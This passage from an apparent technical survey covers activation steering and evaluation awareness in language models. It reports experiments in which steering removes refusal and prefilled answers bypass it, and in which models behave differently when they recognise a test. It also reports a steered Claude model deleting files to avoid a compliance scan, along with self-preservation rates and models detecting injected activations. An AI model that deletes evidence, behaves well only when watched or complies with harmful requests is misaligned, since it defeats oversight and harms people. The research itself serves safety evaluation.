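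Changing one square changes which moves are legal. If the new board had N legal moves, Li and colleagues compared them with the network's N most likely moves and counted both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. They tested 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't:

| Edited board | Average errors after the edit | Average errors if predictions had not changed |
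|---|---|---|
| Reachable | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| Unreachable | 0.06 | 2.59 |

Each wrong move counts as two errors because it also displaces a legal one. An average of 0.06 errors per board therefore means the network's list had no errors for at least 97% of the unreachable boards.

This success is hard to attribute to a hidden pathway, because each board requires a specific set of moves. An accidental pathway would have to add and remove the correct moves on hundreds of different boards, whereas almost any change that favours the intended word can settle a choice between "he" and "she". General disruption would only add errors. The network also can't have memorised the right moves for these positions, because no legal game contains them. The simplest explanation is that the later layers work out legal moves from a representation of the board, even when the board is impossible.

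The way Li and colleagues made the edits strengthens this conclusion, because they trained the probe to recognise boards, not to produce particular moves. Unlike DAS, their procedure did not directly reward finding a shortcut to the desired answer. If the edits had only fooled the probe, we would have no reason to expect the network's moves to match the new board.

The edited activations may be less unusual than the boards, however, because each square is in a familiar state and only the combination is impossible. Li and colleagues did not measure how far the activations had moved from natural ones. Repeating the edit in five layers also overrides any computation that would tend to restore the original board. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about how later layers use the board, but much weaker evidence about how the network keeps track of it during a game.

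The nonlinear probe might also have supplied some of the structure itself. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reduces that concern by arguing that the same network represents the board linearly.

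## Steering with an added direction

Unlike activation patching, steering needs no second run, because the researcher adds the same vector whatever the input. The researcher can also keep adding it at every token of a long rollout. This makes steering convenient for safety evaluation, but it also means the altered activations don't come from any text.

### Making and applying a steering vector

The usual recipe starts from two sets of prompts that differ in one respect. For Alex, these are scratchpads that lead to a threat (D₊) and to a farewell (D₋). The steering vector is the difference between their average activations:

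v = (1/|D₊|) Σ h(x) − (1/|D₋|) Σ h(y), with x from D₊ and y from D₋

Here h is the activation at one chosen layer, usually at the last token. Averaging removes much of what varies within each set but keeps every average difference between the sets. If the threatening scratchpads are also longer and angrier, v will reflect length and anger as well as threat.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, write the steered activation at position i as

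r̃ᵢ = F(r̃₁, …, r̃ᵢ₋₁, sᵢ) + λv

F computes the ordinary activation from the current token sᵢ and the activations before it, and λ sets the steering strength. A negative λ pushes the model away from the concept. The earlier activations are already steered, so they change what F computes for each new token, and the vector is then added again.

A steering vector's length matters as much as its direction. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* that the vector often has to be about as long as the activation it changes, or longer. If the two are equally long and perpendicular, the steered activation points 45 degrees away from the original.

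Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, separate the intended effect of strength from the damage. For each request q, they prepare one answer that shows the concept, A₊, and a matching one that shows its opposite, A₋. They then track two quantities:

preference = log [P(A₊ | q) / P(A₋ | q)]

utility = log [U / (1 − U)], where U = P(A₊ | q) + P(A₋ | q)

Suppose a model gives a positive restaurant review a probability of 3% and a negative one 1%. Its preference is log 3, or about 1.1, and its utility is about −3.2. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.9% and 0.1%, preference doubles to 2.2, but utility falls to −4.6.

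In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, preference rose roughly in proportion to small steering strengths, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and declined as steering grew stronger in either direction. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to steering pushing activations out of the region where natural activations concentrate, often called the activation manifold. They assume that later layers process activations less reliably the further those activations are from this region, and show that curves based on this assumption fit the data well. Other causes could produce similar curves. Their measure of utility is also narrow, since a model that switched to equally good reviews with different wording would score lower.

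### Why no prompt reproduces a steered state

Mishra and colleagues ask whether any prompt could produce the same activations as steering. They prove that *almost surely*, meaning with probability one, none can. The argument has five steps:

1. A prompt is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so all possible prompts fit in a single list. The activations they produce are therefore a countable set of points in a continuous space.
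2. If the network uses smooth activation functions, its activations are *real-analytic* in its weights, which means that they equal their own Taylor series near every point. A real-analytic function that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set that a random draw almost surely misses. Nikolaou and colleagues had used this fact to prove that different prompts almost surely produce different activations.
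3. Let g = ‖r′ₖ − r̃ᵢ‖² be the squared distance between a natural activation from some candidate prompt and the steered one. It is zero only if they match. As a function of the weights and the steering vector, g is also real-analytic. It isn't zero everywhere, because without steering it compares the activations of two different prompts. With random weights and a random vector, a match therefore has probability zero.
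4. Real steering vectors aren't random, but a difference of average activations is itself a real-analytic function of the weights. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which no match occurs, and the same conclusion follows.
5. Someone could choose a vector that forces a match at one token. The activations at the next token would almost surely differ.

The result covers trained models because a finite number of ordinary training steps preserves the property from step 2. There are only countably many prompts, so the probability that any of them matches is also zero.

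Mishra and colleagues also tested three chat models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They removed a direction associated with refusal while the models read ten harmful requests, and added an "evil" persona vector for ten other prompts. They then ran SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations one token at a time. At each position, it tries every token in the vocabulary and keeps the one that matches. SipIt recovered the prompts from natural activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt.

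When the researchers instead chose the nearest token at each position, they usually got the original prompt back, even at high steering strengths. Without steering, this reconstructed prompt produced the model's ordinary behaviour.

### What unreachability leaves open

The theorem applies to almost any change in the activations, however small. Steering at a billionth of the usual strength would almost surely produce an unreachable state, although nobody would expect the output to change noticeably. An unreachable state may be very close to a reachable one. Fractions, like prompts, are countable, so a random number between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a fraction, yet there are fractions as close to it as we like. A model with a limited context window has only finitely many prompts, so there is some gap between the steered state and the nearest reachable one, but the theorem doesn't give its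 size.

The steered state is unreachable whether the added vector has no effect on the next layer or activates a hidden pathway, so the theorem can't distinguish a harmless change from a misleading one. Telling these cases apart requires measuring how far the steered activations are from natural ones and how the difference affects later layers. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness for future work. Their proof doesn't cover the rounding of numbers in real computers, though their tests gave similar results on a model with heavily rounded weights.

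In the experiments, the steered activations were far from those of any token SipIt tried. But SipIt only considers prompts of the same length as the original, so it couldn't have found a long introduction that put the model in a similar state.

Mishra and colleagues therefore also placed up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before the new request. With 32 or 64 examples, the Llama model often complied, yet its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. They infer that the examples and the steering work by different means. But their measure includes every difference between the activations, and adding that many examples changes much that is unrelated to refusal. Measuring only the change along the refusal direction would be a better test.

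Their practical conclusion is that successful steering doesn't show that a user could get the same behaviour with a prompt. Their best evidence, which doesn't depend on the theorem, comes from comparing steering with a simple prefill on 572 harmful requests. The prefill makes the answer begin with "Here". The table shows how often the models appeared to comply.

| Model | No attack | Answer starts with "Here" | Steering |
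|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.1% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% |

The third model had extra training to withstand attacks, and it resisted the prefill completely but not the steering. In the other two, text alone produced nearly the same rate of compliance as steering, even though it can't have produced the same activations. A state that text can't produce can therefore lead to behaviour that text can easily produce. The rates are rough, because the researchers looked for particular strings in the answers and didn't assess whether the answers were useful.

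### Following the curve of natural activations

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, examined distance in tasks where the natural activations form a simple shape. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and averaged its activations for each answer. The seven averages lay in order around a loop, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday. A smooth curve through these points approximates the natural region for this task. They also fitted a curve to the model's output probabilities, which formed a loop too.

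Ordinary steering from one average h₀ towards another h₁ follows a straight line:

h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + th₁

If the seven days were evenly spaced on a perfect circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Tuesday to Friday would be only about 22% of the radius from the centre, far from the point for any day. *Manifold steering* instead follows the curve through Wednesday and Thursday. For both the straight and curved paths, the researchers replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along the path and recorded the output probabilities.

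To measure how natural these outputs were, they added up their distance from the natural output curve along the whole path:

E = ∫₀¹ d(γ(t), M) dt

Here γ(t) is the output distribution at point t, M is the natural output curve, and d is the distance from γ(t) to the nearest distribution on M. The distance between two distributions p and q is −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero when p and q are identical. A lower total means the outputs are more natural.

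| Task | Straight line | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

With straight-line steering, probability also jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Near the middle of some paths, unrelated words together received more probability than any single answer.

Wurgaft and colleagues then searched for activations that would make the outputs follow the natural curve. The paths they found were closer to the activation curve than a straight line was. For days of the week, the paths matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the line. For ages, the R² was only 0.47, so activations can produce fairly natural outputs without staying close to the activation curve.

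This is good evidence that the straight path itself caused the odd outputs. The curved path's success is less surprising, because the curve runs through the average activation for each answer and the intervention came at layer 28 of 32, after which little computation remains. Natural outputs also don't prove that the later layers used their normal mechanism.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found that steering a model's predictions towards a new mean can also change their spread, a side effect that an evaluator could easily miss. They gave Llama-3.2-1B a series of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions had roughly the same mean and spread as the data. They then steered the last-layer activations from those for a mean of 300 towards those for a mean of 700, aiming for 500. Steering in a straight line brought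 the predictions to 500 but made them much more spread out than intended, while steering along a curve fitted to natural activations kept the spread closer to its original value of 100.

The model's predictions can also spread out without an intervention. When the mean of the data switched from 300 to 700, the predictions widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. So an intervention can have the wrong effect even if it puts the model into a state resembling a natural one. A vector meant to make Alex believe the inbox is real might instead make it less certain about its situation in general, and its behaviour might change for that reason.

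### Moving steered activations back

For most concepts, nobody knows what shape the natural activations form. Luo and colleagues therefore trained a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples, on one billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model. They mix each steered activation half and half with noise, then use the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. This should move the activation back towards the natural region while keeping the concept that steering added.

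They checked the diffusion model with the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and spreads of two sets of points. For the one-billion-parameter Llama, activations that their largest diffusion model generated from pure noise scored 0.53, not far from the 0.22 between two samples of real activations. Activations rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder scored 1.99. For the eight-billion-parameter Llama, the generated activations scored 5.93, compared with 2.60 between real samples and 6.91 for the autoencoder, so they were much less realistic.

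The correction improved steering in all three applications tested: sentiment, character traits and features from a sparse autoencoder. At the same level of fluency, as judged by another language model, the corrected text showed the intended concept more strongly. In one example, steering towards scientific testing methods made the model repeat "the determination of the method for" over and over. With the correction, it wrote a coherent sentence on the subject. This suggests that strong steering sometimes fails because the activations are unnatural, even when the direction is right.

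A safety evaluator could apply the same correction to a steered model that misbehaves. If the model still misbehaves in coherent text, gross distortion of the activations becomes a less likely explanation. If the misbehaviour disappears, the result is ambiguous, as in Grant and colleagues' projection test, because the correction may have removed the steering along with the distortion. Correcting unsteered activations is a useful control. In the eight-billion-parameter model, this raised the prediction loss by 0.05, so the correction affects the model even without steering.

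It also treats each token separately, without using the surrounding text, so the corrected activation may be one that occurs naturally in other contexts but not in this one.

### Steering away from the belief that it is a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) points out that it may also behave worse, by complying with a harmful request because nothing seems to be at stake. Steering can reduce this *evaluation awareness* without changing the test.

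Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes a test in which the model faced 100 artificial situations with an opportunity for misconduct, such as deleting evidence against itself. Its output mentioned being tested in more than 80% of these situations, and the model never misbehaved.

Anthropic assembled 14 vectors that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Each of the other four came from a single pair of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" minus "The following is a real scenario". With only one pair, other differences between the prompts don't average out, so these vectors contain those too. Anthropic steered against one vector at a time, at every token.

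All 14 vectors reduced how often the model mentioned being tested. Some also led to misconduct. The highest rates were 8% to 9% of situations, and most of the other vectors produced misconduct in 1% to 5% of situations or none. As a control, Anthropic steered with ten random autoencoder features of the same length as the chosen ones. These reduced mentions of testing by less and produced no misconduct.

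The control makes it unlikely that just any strong disturbance would have had the same effect, but ten random features are too few to rule out a fairly common side effect. If one feature in four caused misconduct, ten chosen at random would all appear harmless about 6% of the time. The control matched the autoencoder features in length, but not the vectors from prompt pairs, which kept their own lengths. The 8% to 9% figure is the highest result from 14 vectors, so it is probably an overestimate for the vector that produced it. Anthropic set the strengths by hand, aiming for the largest effects that didn't badly degrade the text.

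Results from other tests varied. In 50 situations that invited the model to sabotage research, it always mentioned being tested, and steering raised misconduct from zero to a few percent, which is one or a few cases. In a test about financial crime, it mentioned being tested only 10% of the time, and no vector led to misconduct. A version of the model from earlier in training was more sensitive to steering. Anthropic concludes that probably only part of the improvement during training came from evaluation awareness.

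Later models show a similar pattern. According to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, steering that model against evaluation awareness modestly increased its cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts, with little effect on other tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports the same kind of increase and little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its activations largely distinguished tests from real use, but the effects of steering on its behaviour were still modest.

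### Hidden behaviour or damaged caution

The extra misconduct has two main explanations. The steered model may be showing how it would behave if it believed the situation was real. A speaker in the FAR.AI talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* interprets the Sonnet 4.5 results this way, saying we'd expect them if good behaviour depended on recognising a test. Alternatively, steering may have damaged something else, such as the model's tendency to think before taking a drastic step.

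In an Anthropic transcript that illustrates the difficulty, an AI assistant has been sharing company material with students, and an upcoming compliance scan could expose this. Without steering, the model refused to delete the files and did not mention a test. When Anthropic steered against the "testing versus conversation" vector, the model worked through its routine tasks and then deleted the files. It never reasoned about the deletion, though unsteered models that misbehave in such situations usually do. Anthropic suggests that the model may have started taking every available action without considering the ethics, or that steering may have weakened its reasoning.

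Steering can cause misconduct by changing deliberation, even when the vector has no obvious connection with testing. *Section 4b*, from the same notes on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that steering towards peaceful or relaxed states reduced deliberation and increased destructive actions, while steering towards caution or perfectionism did the opposite. Random features are therefore a weak control for the effect of reduced deliberation. A stronger control would use vectors that reduce deliberation by the same amount but leave evaluation awareness intact.

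Other evidence counts against broad damage. In another transcript, the steered model wrote that it was violating the data policy and used the forbidden data anyway, so it evidently still understood the rule. The financial crime results also fit the first explanation better. If the model rarely believed it was being tested in those situations, removing that belief should change little, whereas a general loss of caution should have increased misconduct. However, they may also have been less tempting.

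The passage Mowshowitz quotes also raises the possibility that Claude Opus 4.6 considers whether a request is a test as part of recognising misuse, even in realistic conditions. Even in a real office, someone who receives an implausible email has reason to wonder whether it's fake. Steering with a vector for "fake or suspicious content" could reduce this useful suspicion along with the model's belief that the office doesn't exist. The misconduct would then show what a more gullible model does, which isn't what the evaluator wanted to know.

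The kind of misconduct supports this interpretation. In Anthropic's longer simulated conversations, Sonnet 4.5 passively complied with harmful instructions and was susceptible to leading scenarios. The main change in the later models was also that they cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse them. If evaluation awareness had led the models to hide goals of their own, we'd expect more deception or self-preservation once steering removed that awareness. The tests found little sign of such an increase, although steering may not have removed all of the awareness.

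Anthropic also checked whether the features affected behaviour without steering. It took ten samples from the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 in each of the 100 situations and excluded those that mentioned a test. In the remaining samples, the features' activations predicted misconduct slightly better than chance. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the features play a small role in unsteered behaviour.

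Predicting from activations over the prompt alone also worked, but less well. Those activations are the same in all ten samples of a situation, so this result can come only from differences between situations. The more obviously artificial situations may also have been less tempting.

### Whether steering removes the belief

Steering with a vector can stop a model from mentioning that it is being tested without changing whether it recognises the test. Anthropic suspects that some of its vectors affect what the model mentions more than what it recognises. Mowshowitz reports that steering Opus 4.6 had little effect on its unspoken awareness of being tested, while *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?* (Kroiz, Kocher and Hua) provides evidence that unspoken awareness exists and can be steered. A drop in mentions is therefore weak evidence that the model no longer believes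 it is being tested. The model may also partly counteract the added vector as it continues writing.

Evaluation awareness may be more than one quantity. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates reasoning that treats a request as a test of ability from reasoning that treats it as a test of limits. Across all steering conditions, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often with the first kind of reasoning than with the second. A vector that suppressed both kinds could raise or lower compliance, depending on which was more common.

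The effect of steering also depends on more than how well the activations distinguish tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares training stages of the Olmo model. The distinction was readable after the first stage, became clearer during supervised fine-tuning and then remained stable, but the effect of steering grew with each successive stage. Later training apparently changed how the model responded to the same kind of information.

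Steering both ways along a direction is a simple check on whether it carries the belief that influences behaviour. If it does, pushing towards it and away from it should usually have opposite effects. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-30B-Thinking showed self-preservation in 33.2% of cases without steering, 22.4% when steered one way and 27.0% when steered the other. Because both rates fell, this looks more like a general disturbance than the removal of a belief, though the model's results varied a lot.

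An evaluator could also steer the model in ordinary conversations that give it no reason to suspect a test. Removing the belief that the model is being tested should change very little there, since it doesn't hold that belief. If misconduct rises in those conversations as well, the vector has an effect other than removing the belief.

Steering can be tested more directly on models with known habits. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently during evaluations in order to study this kind of steering. The experiments with Python type hints used such models. If steering removes a model's belief that it is being evaluated, its rate of type hints should fall to the level seen in real use, and the quality of its code should not change. A vector that passes this test might still fail on a model whose evaluation awareness developed in ordinary training.

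Without such checks, the misconduct rate under steering could be higher than the rate in real use, if steering damaged the model's caution, or lower, if the model still partly believed it was being tested. In all the tests, steered Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved no more than unsteered Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4's misconduct rate was about 11% in the artificial situations and over 40% in the sabotage test. This is encouraging, but Sonnet 4 may also have behaved better because it recognised some of the tests.

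Researchers can change the text instead of the activations. *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* describes adding or removing thoughts about being tested in the reasoning of eight open-weight models, then resampling the rest. The answers changed little. They also differed little between natural rollouts with and without such thoughts, so the small effect probably isn't due only to inserted sentences having weak influence. The study doesn't cover evaluation awareness that the models don't verbalise.

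Changing the prompt can address the source of the belief more directly. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness depended on how plausible the task was, and that removing the system prompt's instructions to reflect on the situation eliminated it, even in capable models. But those instructions may also have encouraged general caution, so an evaluator who removes them should repeat the comparison in situations that are clearly not tests.

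## Whether models notice that their activations were changed

Steering a model away from the belief that it is being tested can backfire if the model detects the steering. An assistant in a real office would not have vectors added to its activations, so a model that detected one would have a new reason to think it was in an experiment. More generally, if a model reacts to the intervention itself, the researcher measures that reaction along with the effect of the intended state. For example, if Alex threatens Kyle less often under steering, the added concept may have changed the decision, or Alex may have become cautious because something seemed wrong.

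A model could detect steering in two ways. It could infer the change from the strange text it has already written, as any reader could, or its later layers could respond to the altered activations before any strange text appears.

### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested Claude models with *concept injection*, which means steering a model with the vector for a known concept while asking about its internal state. The basic experiment has four steps:

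1. Compute a vector for a word such as "bread" by taking the activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for 100 other words.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so on half of the trials.
3. Start adding the vector just before the line that announces the first trial, and keep adding it while the model replies.
4. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

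Another model judged the replies. A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, claimed to detect an injected concept, named the right one, and didn't mention the concept before making that claim. The order matters because steering makes a model talk about the concept whether or not it detects the injection. If the model wrote "bread" first, it could infer the injection from its own words.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one. If the true rate of false claims were 3%, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 trials, so the difference between trials with and without an injection is hard to attribute to chance.

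Lindsey also asked 20 unrelated questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Injection did not make the model say yes to these more often. Random vectors had much less effect than concept vectors. The model reported nothing until the random vectors were as long as a concept vector at four times the usual strength, and even then it reported something in only 9 of 100 trials.

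Safety evaluators don't usually warn a model about injections. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% of the time with one. Just two of the 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the injected concept, so explicit reports are probably rare in ordinary steering experiments.

### Making a model accept a word it didn't choose

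Lindsey then combined injection with prefilling. The researcher gives the model a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asks what word comes to mind. The researcher prefills an unrelated answer, "bread", and asks whether the model meant to say that or it was an accident. Models typically answer that it was an accident. But if the researcher injects the "bread" vector over the sentence, before the prefilled word, the model more often answers that it meant to say "bread" and makes up a reason.

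Lindsey tested 50 sentence-word pairs and measured how much injection reduced the share of replies in which the model disowned the word. The baseline was the share without injection or with an unrelated concept injected, whichever was lower. The reduction was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and smaller in many other models. Injecting the vector after the prefilled word, during the question about whether it was an accident, had no similar effect. Having the concept active while the model answers is therefore not enough to produce the reduction.

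The text is the same with and without the injection, so if the model judged the word by working out from the text what it would have said, it should give the same answer both times. The change in its answer suggests that the model uses activations stored at earlier positions. Lindsey proposes that these include its prediction of the next word, which serves as a record of what it intended to say. Some attention heads may compare that prediction with the word that appeared.

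But the injection may instead have changed how the model interpreted the sentence. If the stored activations connect the painting with bread, "bread" is a reasonable answer, and the model could accept it without any record of an intention. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, but a model can copy a sentence correctly and still make an odd association with it. Patching could help separate the two explanations. The researcher would inject the vector over the sentence but restore the ordinary activations just before the reply, where the model predicts its first word. If the model disowned "bread" again, the stored prediction would be the better explanation.

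The injection worked best slightly past the middle of the network. Injecting at the layer that worked best for reporting injected thoughts had no effect here, so Lindsey infers that the two abilities rely on different mechanisms. A model that fails to report an injection might therefore still use the altered activations to decide whether a piece of text is its own.

### A general tendency to say yes

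An injection can also raise the probability of "yes" whatever the question is. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found this in Llama-3.1-8B, in *Detecting the Disturbance*. After they adjusted for the model's usual preference for "no", it seemed to detect injections with up to 97.3% accuracy. But the same vectors raised the score for "yes" on factual questions whose answer is no. In the strongest setting, the score rose by 3.19 for the question about injection and by 3.22 for the factual ones. The two increases correlated at 0.999 across 40 settings, so the model's answers gave no evidence of detection.

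The researchers then asked questions that the model couldn't answer correctly just by tending to say yes. When they altered the activations over one of ten sentences, the model picked the right sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It also identified which of two sentences had the stronger injection with up to 83% accuracy. Both results held only for injections in the early layers.

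Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, used a similar test but let the model answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't draw on anything it had already written. Three models found the altered position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, but the researchers had selected the concepts because the models located them well. False alarms varied widely. With one set of shuffled labels, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered "none" in only 13% of unaltered trials.

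Zou and colleagues traced the reports to two groups of attention heads. One group, in the middle layers, affects whether the model reports a change, while one or two heads in a later layer help select the position. Restoring the first group's unaltered outputs suppressed the reports even when the later heads still carried information about the position. A model can therefore contain information about where a researcher changed its activations and still answer that nothing changed.

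### Knowing that something changed, but not what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's basic experiment with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, 53.9% of Qwen's coherent replies and 31.7% of Llama's reported an injection. Without steering, neither model reported one, in 30 runs for Qwen and 50 for Llama. But the models named the right concept at most 14% of the time, and 74.8% of Qwen's wrong answers were "apple".

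If the models could tell what had changed, their wrong guesses should at least be related to the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. Two further experiments support this. Prefilling the concept word earlier in the conversation improved the models' ability to name the concept more than their ability to detect the injection. When the researchers stopped steering Qwen before its reply, it claimed to detect an injection about as often but mentioned the injected concept much less often, at least for injections in the middle and later layers.

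They also tried to find out whether a model has direct access to its altered state or infers its answer, as an outside observer might. They showed the steered model a transcript and asked whether a researcher had injected a thought into a different model. The steered model has no evidence about the other model's state, so any extra "yes" answers must come from steering's effect on how it responds. At many layers, it said yes about the other model as often as about itself.

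At some early layers, the model said yes much more often about itself than about another model. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this as evidence of direct access, but they have since lost confidence in that interpretation. The question about the other model came in a much longer prompt, and when they asked about the model itself in a similarly long prompt, it said yes less often. When they asked about another model in a short prompt, the rate of yes answers rose substantially, though it often stayed below the rate for the model itself. The remaining difference favours direct access, but the short prompt about another model used an unfamiliar speaker role, which might also have affected the answers.

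Steering also made Qwen agree with some absurd claims. At one setting, it said in 29% of replies that it felt it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported the real injection more often, but these rates suggest that some of the reported detections come from a willingness to agree with strange claims in this format.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that correct answers in Lindsey's design can't show whether a model is detecting altered activations or just an unusual state, because both are present on exactly the same trials. They therefore added trials that left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injection on these trials too. Even when given a third answer option for manipulation through the prompt, the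 models couldn't reliably distinguish it from injection.

This is a strong objection to the claim that these models monitor their own activations. It is less reassuring to someone running a steering experiment, because a model may behave differently even if it detects only that something is wrong.

### Detection that doesn't reach the answer

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) applied a steering vector to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first turn of a conversation. They then removed the vector and asked the model about it, so any detection had to come from activations stored during that turn.

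Without background information, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document that explained how a model can access its earlier activations and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9%, while the false-positive rate rose by 0.6 percentage points, to 0.8%. A general willingness to say yes would have raised the false-positive rate more. Answers to control questions with clear factual answers hardly changed, although answers to some confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points.

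Other prompts worked without the accurate information, so that information may not have taught the model how to introspect. Asking vaguely whether a concept seemed especially salient, after filler text of the same length as the accurate document, gave 84% accuracy, where chance is 50%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the accurate document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. The prompt may therefore affect whether a model reports what it has detected more than the detection itself.

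Measurements inside Qwen support this explanation. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues converted the activations at each layer into word probabilities, the signal for "yes" was strongest around layers 58 to 62 of 64, and then fell sharply. These probabilities also contained some information about which concept the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald object that steering makes a concept's name more likely whether or not the model has recognised the concept, so this part of the evidence is weaker.

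Training a model to refuse requests may also suppress its reports of injections. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) removed the direction associated with refusal from Gemma3-27B's activations. The detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the false positive rate rose from zero to 7.3%. Removing that direction is itself an intervention, so the higher detection rate doesn't show how often the ordinary model detects an injection. But the increase makes a "no" weak evidence that the model registered nothing. A "yes" can be equally uninformative, since the version of Gemma without chat training claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one.

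### Recovering from steering in the middle of an answer

A model may also react to steering when nobody asks about it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday and technical tasks while steering them towards an unrelated subject at every token. In one example, they steered Llama-3.3-70B towards body positions while it explained how to calculate probabilities. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability. A judge scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

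Llama-3.3-70B openly restarted in 7.4% of its steered answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models did so in fewer than 1% of answers. No restarts occurred in 7,892 trials without steering, so steering evidently caused the restarts, but it could have done so through the altered activations or through the off-topic text it produced.

To separate these causes, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered answers and prefilled them in a fresh run without steering. The model then had the same odd text in its context, but nothing directly changed its activations.

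| Run | Off-topic text | Steering | Restarts | Restarts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | No | No | 0% | – |
| Steered answer | Yes | Yes | 2–3% | about 50% |
| Prefilled with steered text | Yes | No | 7–13.5% | about 95% |

Restarts became more common in the prefilled runs, where the activations were not altered. The text alone is therefore enough to cause a restart, without the model detecting any change to its activations. Steering also seems to interfere with successful correction.

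The control also changes how off-policy the text is. Off-topic text is a likely continuation for the steered model while the vector is active, but it is strongly off-policy for the unsteered model, which may partly explain why the unsteered model corrected it more often. The openings also came from answers that the steered model had later corrected, so they may have been easier to recognise as mistakes than other off-topic text. Neither point undermines the finding that a restart doesn't require altered activations.

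Evaluators could use the same control when a steered model misbehaves. They could take the transcript where Claude Sonnet 4.5 deleted files under steering, cut it just before the deletion, and sample many continuations with the steering turned off. If the model still deleted the files, the earlier text would be enough to produce the deletion. If it didn't, the deletion would depend on the steering at that point.

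McKenzie and colleagues also asked what keeps an answer on topic after a correction, while the steering continues. Recent on-topic text might be enough, since a model tends to continue what it has been writing. They tested this with 447 episodes of recovery, comparing three kinds of steered text on a separate 100-point relevance scale:

- Text with no prefix scored 8.7.
- Text that followed an on-topic prefix, as long as the part after the correction, scored 30.4.
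- The text that the model wrote after its own correction scored 54.5.

The prefix therefore accounts for roughly half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the rest could come from the wording of the correction, which may be better context than ordinary on-topic text, or from an internal mechanism that resists steering. Selection may also contribute, because they define a recovery as a restart that improves the answer. The third group therefore contains only successful corrections, while the second includes every continuation. Resampling the steered model from just after each "wait" and scoring all the results would remove this selection bias.

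Some evidence suggests that the model's internal features contribute to restarts. Setting 26 autoencoder features to zero reduced restarts by 25%, while zeroing random features did not reduce successful recoveries. The 26 features could still be responding to the off-topic text rather than to the steering.

### Why steering should be detectable

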